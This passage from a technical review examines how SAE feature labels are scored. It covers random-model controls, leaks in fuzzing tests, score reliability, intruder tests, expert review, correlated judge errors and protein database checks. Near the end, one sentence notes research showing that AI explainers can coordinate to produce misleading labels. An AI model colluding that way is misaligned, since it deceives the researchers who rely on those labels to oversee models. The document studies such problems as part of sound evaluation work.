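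## Controls with random models, random features and no label

A label score is hard to judge without knowing what the same test gives when there is little or nothing to find. Researchers have measured this by replacing the language model, the SAE's features or the label, one at a time. Many scores barely fell, but the reasons and the implications for labels differ from case to case.

### SAEs on random models

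In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. The second replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and spread. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. None of these random models can predict text, so features in their later layers cannot reflect learned computation.

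For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, in which label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Results were similar with detection scoring and with SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

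Another control helps explain the result. Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so that "tasks" had a different vector at each appearance. Label scores dropped to about chance, whereas random weights with consistent embeddings had given features with good scores. The scores therefore depend mainly on whether the model's state still shows which token it has read.

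A random network can preserve this information. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. If the input *x* is a sum of a few concept directions, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* lists the concepts' strengths, then

$$x = Dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The output is a sum of the same few concepts along new directions. In the earlier example with three concepts in two dimensions, if *W* adds the second number to the first, the direction for Korean text changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0.37, 0.87). It remains distinct from the directions for citations and HTTP requests, which also remain distinct from each other. Every Korean passage now gives a state along the new direction, so an SAE can learn that direction instead of the old one.

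Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU. SAEs could reconstruct the output from few active features, even when the input was noise with no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in the Pythia models. Structure created by the network could explain good reconstruction but would not explain why so many features match particular words.

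### Features for single tokens

The features of the random models are mostly simple. In the untrained Pythia 6.9B, one feature responds to the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches or running shoes. In a model with random weights and embeddings, a feature responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer labelled the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so even a simple feature can get a bad label.

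Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity by the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. If token *i* accounts for a share $p_i$ of the feature's total activation in its top examples, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy stayed low in random models but rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract concepts.

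In random models, features with high entropy, meaning they responded to many different tokens, tended to have worse labels. Trained models had some high-entropy features with good labels. These features are the most likely to be worth finding, but they are not visible in the average label score. Entropy alone cannot identify them either, because the model with noise for embeddings had high entropy throughout and useless labels.

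### Tests with known concepts

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with eight measures of SAE quality, compared SAEs trained on layer 10 of Pythia 1B before and after the model's own training. Each SAE had 16,000 features. The labels' detection scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. The test may have hidden part of the difference, because ten of the 14 test sequences for each feature were random text. A scorer that always answered "inactive" would therefore be right about 71% of the time.

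Sparse probing separated the two models much better. This test uses difference in means to find a feature for a given concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, then measures how well a simple classifier recognises the concept in new texts from that feature alone. Features from the trained model did significantly better than those from the random model. The random model's features were about as good as, or worse than, single dimensions of its internal state, so its SAE had added nothing useful for this task.

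Part of the gap comes from the models rather than the SAEs. A classifier with access to the whole internal state reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two models' scores directly, because they designed their measures to compare different SAEs on one model. The 84% accuracy is further evidence that a random network retains a lot of information about its input.

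Two other measures gave conflicting results. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off a few features stops a classifier from confusing two concepts, such as gender and profession. The trained model scored better on this measure. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the features for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts unharmed, and here the random model scored better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a later audit by Chanin, found both measures unreliable at their standard settings and advised against using them. Sparse probing is therefore the best evidence in *SAEBench* that training affects the features.

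A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarised replies from Karvonen, Samuel Marks and others, who considered Heap and colleagues' findings valid but partly a product of the labelling pipeline. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs might learn features of the data rather than of the model. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because many concepts are tied to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Simon and Zou ran a similar control on protein models, using shuffled weights.

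The random-model control therefore shows that a high average label score is not enough to conclude that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The labels can still be correct. "The word *trainers*" would be a correct label for the feature in the untrained model, and its high score would be accurate.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and fixed part of the SAE at random values. They built three baselines:

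- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder trains normally.
- The frozen encoder has random weights that never change, so each feature's activation pattern is largely random. Only the activation threshold and the decoder train.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, which can move during training as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.

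The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. To compute label scores, GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each of 200 features and then used it to classify 50 active and 50 inactive texts. Korznikov and colleagues also used sparse probing and a causal editing test, in which they replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

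The paper's headline result is that the baselines score 0.87 on labels against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything, as the averages over three training runs show:

| SAE (BatchTopK design) | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
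| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, while the headline editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The soft-frozen decoder reached a label score of 0.88, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would fail on the intended fact but leave the others intact. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, a frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore a poor result. The trained SAE of the same design on Llama scored only 0.53, which suggests that the editing test could hardly distinguish a good SAE from a useless one in that layer.

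### Why the random baselines score well

The frozen decoder does well on labels and probing because both tests depend on when a feature is active, which the trained encoder controls, and not on the feature's direction. For this baseline, Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real states, so even these random directions favour the parts of the space that the model uses most. Editing does depend on the directions, and the frozen decoder does much worse at it than a trained one.

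The frozen encoder benefits from selection, because sparse probing picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept and some will match by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues point out. It also benefits from the language model, which represents similar texts by similar states, so even a random direction tends to pick out texts that have something in common.

The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker control than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any allowed direction coinciding with a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can carry useful information without coinciding with the true one. Suppose that *r* is the random starting direction and *t* is a true feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can move the decoder's direction to

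$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

This meets the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore align substantially with the true features while staying close to its starting point.

Results under tighter constraints support this reading. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the largest possible similarity with a perpendicular target fell to 0.31, but the editing score was still 0.68. When they fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.56. A small learned adjustment seems to account for most of the editing performance. This fits their observation that ordinary SAEs reach most of their final reconstruction quality in the first 5% of training, while most directions have barely moved, but it does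 not show that learned directions are unnecessary.

The trained SAEs were also usually better, though often only slightly. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, they explained significantly more variance than frozen baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The label scores come from a single run and were not tested for significance.

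The strongest evidence against relying on reconstruction comes from artificial data whose true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated states from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions far more common than others, and gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. It had no such advantage on real models, where the frozen versions again came close to the trained ones.

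Some tests do separate trained from random features. For an image model, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores based on matching features to annotated concepts dropped sharply for both controls. But on CKNNA, an existing measure, the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones. A benchmark that used CKNNA without such a control could therefore have ranked a worse SAE higher.

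Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They propose that anyone who presents a new SAE design should train all three baselines on the same data, run the same tests, repeat the training where possible, and report the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. A large gap would be evidence that the SAE has learned something, while a small gap could mean either that it has not or that the test cannot detect the difference.

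### Scoring without the label

A high fuzzing score does not prove that a feature's label is good, even if the feature is real. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for an SAE on GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 excerpts in which the feature is active and five in which it is not, with some tokens marked in each. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code.

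The number of marked tokens reveals whether an excerpt is active. In an active excerpt, the program marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest. An inactive excerpt has no activations, so the program marks *n* random tokens, where *n* is the average number of active tokens in the active excerpts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the program leaves unmarked in active excerpts, so inactive excerpts have more marks on average.

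Suppose every active excerpt contains three active tokens, with activations of 8, 2 and 1. The threshold is 2.4, so each active excerpt has one mark. But the program counts three active tokens, so each inactive excerpt has three marks. Anyone who notices this can answer every question correctly without reading the label or the text. In the stored tests, active excerpts had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones had 3.6.

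Chen's count rule classifies an excerpt as active unless it has exactly *n* marks. Every inactive excerpt has *n* marks, so the rule is wrong only on the roughly 6% of active excerpts that also have *n* marks. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (0.94 + 1.00)/2, or about 0.97. Over 500 features, Chen measured 0.969 for the rule and 0.838 for the language models that originally scored the labels.

The rule has an unfair advantage, because it needs to know *n*, which the program calculates from the activations. Chen therefore also tested rules that have to manage without it:

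| Rule for answering "active" | What it needs | GPT-2, 500 new features | Gemma 2 2B, 27 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The excerpt has fewer marks than the highest count in the test | The marks on all excerpts | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| The marks form one unbroken stretch | The marks on one excerpt | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Language-model scorers, for comparison | The label and the marked text | 0.844 | 0.794 |

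Chen found the first two rules by examining earlier results but fixed them before testing them on the new GPT-2 features. The tests on Gemma were too few to show whether either rule differs from the scorers.

Other tests leak the answer through the positions of the marks. The stored GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the active ones the strongest activation is on the ninth token. The rule "active if the ninth token has a mark" scores 0.979. In test items that Chen built by following the current code of the delphi pipeline, every inactive excerpt has a mark at one fixed position, but only 4.3% of active excerpts do.

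OpenAI's simulation data have a different problem, since they mix texts that activate a neuron strongly with random texts. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the top five texts and 0 for every other token has a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulation. A simulator can therefore get a sizeable score by recognising the right texts, without identifying which tokens in them matter. The comparison does not show that GPT-4 did badly, because GPT-4, unlike the rule, was not told which texts were the top five.

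### Whether scorers use the leaks

A leak matters most if the scorers use it, and Chen found little sign that they used the number of marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, the two main scorers, were no less likely to accept active excerpts that had the same number of marks as the inactive ones. The position of the marks may have influenced Gemini. It accepted active excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the centre token had no mark, although such excerpts may be harder to judge. The difference for Llama was under four points and could be due to chance.

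Chen removed the leak in a more direct test, giving each inactive excerpt the marks of an active one so that the number and position of marks no longer showed which excerpts were active. The count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is chance. In a new run, Llama scored 0.861 on the original excerpts, and its score changed by only 0.001 with the new marks, so it must have been using something other than the marks. Paulo and colleagues' random labels scored close to chance, which also suggests that scorers perform poorly without a suitable label.

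For simulation, Chen built a cleaner test from ordinary web text. Each of 49 features had ten passages of up to 64 tokens, usually five in which the feature was active and five random ones. Chen placed the active token at a random position, and a rule that always predicts activation at the centre had a correlation of 0.003. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had a mean correlation with the actual activations of 0.331 when it was given the real label and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

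These labels clearly contain information about their features, but they are far from complete, since a correlation of 0.33 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in activation. Some of the missing accuracy may come from the scorer rather than the labels.

Jev scored higher, at 0.478, on the stored excerpts, which had the active token in the middle. When Chen varied excerpt length and centring separately, shorter excerpts raised the score by 0.084 and centring had almost no effect. Scores from tests with different excerpt lengths are therefore not directly comparable, even without a leak.

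### A reporting standard and its limits

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathrm{score}(\text{real label}) > S \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{score}(\text{shuffled label}) \le S$$

Here *S* is the best score that any rule from a list fixed in advance achieves on the same test items without reading the label or the text. The stored GPT-2 tests fail the first condition, because *S* is at least 0.969 and the scorers reached 0.838. Their labels may still carry information, but these scores cannot prove it.

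Chen recommends reporting *S* beside every label score, cutting passages at random positions, and marking inactive excerpts in the same pattern as active ones. For simulation, researchers should also report how much of the score comes from ranking tokens within a passage. In the clean test with Jev, ranking within passages accounted for 0.285 of the 0.331 score, so the labels did more than identify the right passages.

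The leaks also do not show that published rankings are wrong. A leak that raises every dictionary's score equally does not change their order. Chen compared Jev's scores for the same features on stored and clean excerpts and found a rank correlation of 0.73, with no clear sign that the leak had changed the order. In a check with an artificial leak, the test never signalled a reordering, but that leak hardly changed the order of the features, so it remains unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering.

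Chen also re-examined the 0.03 advantage in fuzzing that Paulo and colleagues found for the larger of their two Gemma dictionaries. Chen's own run did not reproduce this advantage. With the original marks, the smaller dictionary scored 0.025 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the leak changed the gap by only 0.004, so the marks do not seem to explain the published advantage.

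Chen's standard applies only to the label. A correct label for the "trainers" feature in the untrained Pythia model could meet both conditions, so a study also needs a random-model control to show that a model has learned a concept.

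## Repeated scoring and human review

A label score can beat every control and still change when someone repeats the test. To measure how often this happens, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features per experiment from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, kept Gemini Flash as the scorer, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

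- The corpus was the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code.
- Each of five draws took ten random passages from the 100 that activate the feature most.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The wording was the original label or one of three paraphrases, all scored on the same passages.

For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, after each of five draws. The label's detection score was 0.65 each time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the label hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the differences to the test passages.

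### The intraclass correlation

The study summarises such changes with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value near 1 means that features keep their scores from one round to the next. A value near 0 means that a feature's score in one round is almost no guide to its score in another. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the usual estimate for *k* rounds:

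$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{B - W}{B + (k-1)\,W}$$

Here *W* is the average variance of a feature's own scores, and *B* is *k* times the variance of the features' averages. The following invented examples each have three features and two rounds:

| | Stable scores | Unstable scores | Similar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| Feature B | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6 |
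| Feature C | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Average of each round | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| ICC | 0.95 | −0.29 | 0.20 |

With stable scores, the features average 0.85, 0.6 and 0.35, so *B* is 0.125 and *W* is 0.0033. With unstable scores, the best feature changes from A to B and the estimate is negative, which researchers usually treat as zero. Every round averages 0.6 in both cases, so the round averages don't reveal the instability.

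The measured values, with Pythia first and Apertus second, were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

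By the study's standard, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. Simulation and detection scores stayed consistent when only the label's wording changed, so the scorer was responding to the label's meaning. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have inflated this result, but paraphrases by GPT-4o mini gave similar values on Pythia (0.80 and 0.87). A new draw changed the scores far more than rewording the label did.

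Some of the disagreement between corpora may arise because a feature responds to different things in each. One Pythia feature got labels about infections and disease on ordinary text and about computer viruses on code, and both could be correct. This is less likely to explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, since both contain general web text.

### Steady averages and changing lists

Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, but the top-ten feature lists from two different draws shared fewer than one feature on average. Chance would give about 0.4. Simulation and purity lists also shared fewer than one feature on average, while fuzzing lists shared about two. When only the wording changed, simulation lists shared about seven features and detection lists about nine.

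The average is steady because it covers some 240 features, whose errors mostly cancel. Detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.057, so the average should vary by only about 0.004. But a top-ten list favors features whose errors raised their scores. With an ICC of 0.18, a feature that scores 0.73 in one draw, two standard deviations above the average, should score only about 0.64 in the next. The small test makes this worse. Each detection score came from ten active and ten inactive passages, so a single changed answer moved it by 0.05, which could put a feature on the list or take it off.

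Anyone who picks features by score, whether to steer a model or to study them closely, should therefore score the chosen ones again on new passages. Averaging over *m* draws also helps. If the errors are independent, the reliability of the average is

$$\frac{m\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

Detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75. Using a larger test should have a similar effect to adding draws, so the scores of Paulo and colleagues, who used 100 examples of each kind, are probably steadier than these.

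Average simulation scores varied between draws, from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus, and ranking the five draws by average score gave the same order on both models. The two models have no features in common, so something in the test itself, such as the arrangement of the passages, probably raised or lowered all the scores in a draw together. Liljequist and colleagues warn that the version of the ICC used here for draws is misleading when this happens. In the example with stable scores, lowering every second-round score by 0.3 would cut the ICC from 0.95 to 0.44 without changing the order of the features. But such a shift cannot change a top-ten list, and those lists hardly overlapped either, so the simulation rankings themselves were unstable.

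A low ICC can also mean that the features differ little. In the last column of the invented example, the errors are the same size as in the first, but the ICC is 0.20 because the features are close together. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes a similar effect in brain imaging, where choosing participants of more varied ages can raise the ICC. This probably affects the fuzzing results too, since average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance. Paulo and colleagues found medians of 0.73 to 0.81 for SAE features, so the low ICCs are weak evidence against fuzzing as other researchers use it.

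Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that pipeline choices affect scores more than SAE design does. In their results table, SAE design accounts for at most 3% of the variance in seven of eight combinations of model and score, and for 15% in the eighth (the paper's text gives slightly different figures). So a difference between two papers' scores is poor evidence that one SAE is better, unless both papers used the same pipeline. The shares could differ in other setups, because the study covers only three SAE designs, one layer per model and one scorer.

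All of this concerns reliability, which is necessary for validity but not sufficient. A scorer that made the same mistake in every round would have a high ICC. Chen points out that a leak in the test items adds no variance if it is present in every setting, so repeated scoring cannot detect it.

### Scoring features without a label

A label score depends on the explainer as well as on the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) replaces the explainer with an intruder test. The judge, a person or a language model, reads four excerpts that activate a feature at similar strength and one intruder that does not, and tries to pick out the intruder. The active tokens are marked in the four excerpts, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. A random guess is correct 20% of the time.

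The test uses no labels, so nobody has to write them and their wording can't affect the result. A feature also doesn't need a short description to count as clear. A reader who sees "can't" in four excerpts and "the train was late" in the fifth can find the intruder without deciding what to call the pattern. But the result doesn't help anyone search for a concept and, as in other tests with random negatives, it doesn't show where the pattern stops.

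Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% among the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.84. Fuzzing and detection scores, which need labels, correlated with the human results at 0.69 and 0.50.

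In a variant of the test, all five excerpts activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different part of the feature's activation range. Llama 3.1 70B identified a weakly activating excerpt among the strongest ones 51% of the time. This suggests that some features respond to different things when weakly and strongly active, a difference that a single label would not capture.

A judge can still be biased when the label is removed. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the intruder test to Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 141 features of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. Seventeen features passed by scoring at least 0.5. They then tried a simple rule that used only which amino acids were marked. The rule found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for Claude, and 16 of the same 17 features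 passed. Claude had also seen protein names and nearby database annotations, but much of its success could have come from noticing a repeated amino acid. Using intruders with the same marked amino acids as the other examples would test whether a judge recognises anything more.

The judge's settings also affect its accuracy. On 20 features with known answers, Claude's accuracy was 17%, below chance, when it could write only 16 tokens, and 97% when it could write 512. Without testing Claude on these features, Jedryszek and Crook might have concluded that almost no feature had a pattern.

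### Expert review of a whole dictionary

Human review avoids some of these problems. In Kim and colleagues' DECODE system, experts judged a small sample, and a trained classifier extended their judgements to all 16,384 features of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each label had a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score.

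The experts first compared pairs of similar features, then judged whether the labels fitted the examples, and finally decided what had gone wrong with the labels that did not fit. The comparison was meant to find pairs that divide a concept arbitrarily. In one such pair, both features had accurate labels, but one was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except for "state", which had its own feature.

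Each of the three experts spent about two hours on 138 to 168 judgements. After the classifier had extended them, the features fell into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match the pattern in the examples | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
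| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three experts attributed most failures to noisy activations, which a better explainer could not fix. This category may be too broad, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, or with a clear effect only on the output, may need a separate category. The share also depends on the dictionary, the examples or the reviewer's standards, since it was 78% in Meng and colleagues' hand check.

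The classifier made more than 99% of the assignments behind these percentages. The experts gave a final category to only 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and the first expert's 731 features in "missed context" are based on two examples. For the last two stages, the classifier used label scores, agreement among explainers, and activation statistics as inputs. Its assignments therefore partly depend on the same scores that human review was meant to check.

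To test the categories, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers judged these features separately, without seeing the experts' categories. The researcher then made the final decision after consulting Claude's reasons. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one:

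| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Label scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier's extensions | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert's hand judgements only | 0.60–0.65 |
| The classifier's extensions only | 0.23–0.29 |

Combining the three experts' results raised the score from about 0.4 to 0.62, mainly because hand judgements replaced the classifier's answers. This replacement gave a net gain of 158 correct answers, and majority voting added 9. Each of the 233 features had a hand judgement from at least one expert, so the combined score doesn't test the classifier or show that three experts can validate the whole dictionary. The figures for the extensions alone are a better guide to the other 16,000 or so features, though they may be too low because the system had chosen ambiguous features for the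 experts to inspect. The reference set is also one researcher's interpretation, not an independent ground truth.

Three experts can check a few hundred features and identify the main kind of failure, but they cannot reliably categorise each feature in the dictionary. A random sample would give a better estimate of the proportion in each category, without a classifier. If experts judged 200 random features and found 45% well explained, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

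Human judgement corrected one serious error of the score-only method, which recognised only 10% of the noisy features and called 58% of them well explained. Each expert's results identified 67–87% of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to scoring, because the method accepted labels with an average score above 0.35, even though guessing gives about 0.5.

Experts also disagree, and the labels can influence their judgements. Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, and the experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones. One expert read the explainers' shared description, "missing", before the examples and rejected it after finding few matches. The expert reversed the decision after looking more closely and seeing that phrases such as "citation omitted" fitted the description. Kim and colleagues recommend reading the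 examples first.

In another study, *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated 40 feature interpretations without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. They agreed much more closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.84. This may be partly because the sample deliberately covered low, middle and high scores, and weighted kappa, like the ICC, tends to be higher when the cases differ more.

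### When agreement is evidence

DECODE treats agreement among explainers as a sign that a label is reliable. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the explainers make the same mistake. Suppose two explainers each label about 70% of features correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of features and both are wrong on 9%. If they choose the same wrong label in a tenth of the cases where both are wrong, a label they agree on is right about 98% of the time.

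Now suppose the two explainers tend to mislabel the same features, so that both are wrong 25% of the time and both are right 65% of the time. If they give the same wrong label in 87% of the cases where both are wrong, a label they agree on is right 75% of the time, which is little better than the 70% for one explainer alone.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test on a subject other than feature labelling, models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs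 as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models that choose between fixed answers, and found that the judges agreed with one another more than with human labels.

Explainers are also more likely to make the same mistake because they usually read similar examples. Their agreement may then show only that those examples support the label. Agreement is stronger evidence for the label if each explainer reads different passages.

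The intruder test results also fit this pattern. Llama 3.1 70B's scores correlated at 0.88 with Claude's but at 0.77 with human scores. Errors shared by the two models could explain the gap, but so could noise in the human scores, since people saw only 10 to 20 trials per feature and the models saw 100.

Comparing a judge with people therefore gives better evidence than comparing it with a second model from the same developer. *C²R* (2026), which presents a training method for SAEs, reports both comparisons. Its judge, GPT-5 mini, matched human answers 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. Its correlations with GPT-5 were higher, at 0.81 to 0.94, but both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes.

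Contradictions can expose some errors without a reference answer. A model that accepts both a statement and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that consistent, shared errors produce no contradictions. Research has also shown that explainers can coordinate to produce misleading labels, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that the labels are correct.

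Testing a disputed label on new text, as SAGE does, is a better check because the feature's activation does not depend on any judge's opinion.

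## Protein features checked against biological databases

Checking a label for a text feature nearly always requires a human or a language model to judge whether a passage fits it. For protein features, a program can instead compare the activations with existing annotations. Biologists have worked out which residues of many proteins bind a metal ion, form a helix or take part in a chemical reaction, and curators collect these findings as annotations. The standard collection is Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the UniProt database. Its curators wrote the annotations without knowing about the features.

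Checking features against databases has weaknesses. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that ELM, a database of short functional patterns in the proteins of animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes, had only about 350 entries in 2025. A feature without a match may therefore respond to something real that nobody has recorded. Curators also assign many annotations because a protein resembles one studied in the laboratory, so a match may show only that the model and the curators relied on the same sequence similarity.

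### Matching features to Swiss-Prot concepts

In the InterPLM study, Simon and Zou trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, which has 8 million parameters. They drew 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins at random and turned their annotations into 433 concepts, including zinc fingers, signal peptides (tags that direct where the cell sends a protein) and many types of domain (sections of a protein with their own structure or function). Each concept is either present or absent at each residue. They rescaled each feature's activations to a maximum of 1, converted them to on or off at five thresholds, and kept the threshold at which the feature best matched the concept.

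With 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds, each layer allows about 22 million comparisons, so some good matches will arise by chance. Simon and Zou therefore split the proteins into two halves and counted a match only if its F1 score was above 0.5 on both. This removes most chance matches, but the halves are not fully independent because a random split probably puts closely related proteins in both.

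An ordinary F1 score would have rejected many features that a biologist would find meaningful. The feature for tyrosine recombinases, which is active on two positions in a domain hundreds of residues long, is an extreme case. It was active on nothing else in the test set, so its precision was perfect, but it missed almost all the residues that carry the annotation. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision per residue and changed recall to count domains:

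$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active residues inside the concept}}{\text{all active residues}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one active residue}}{\text{all domains}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

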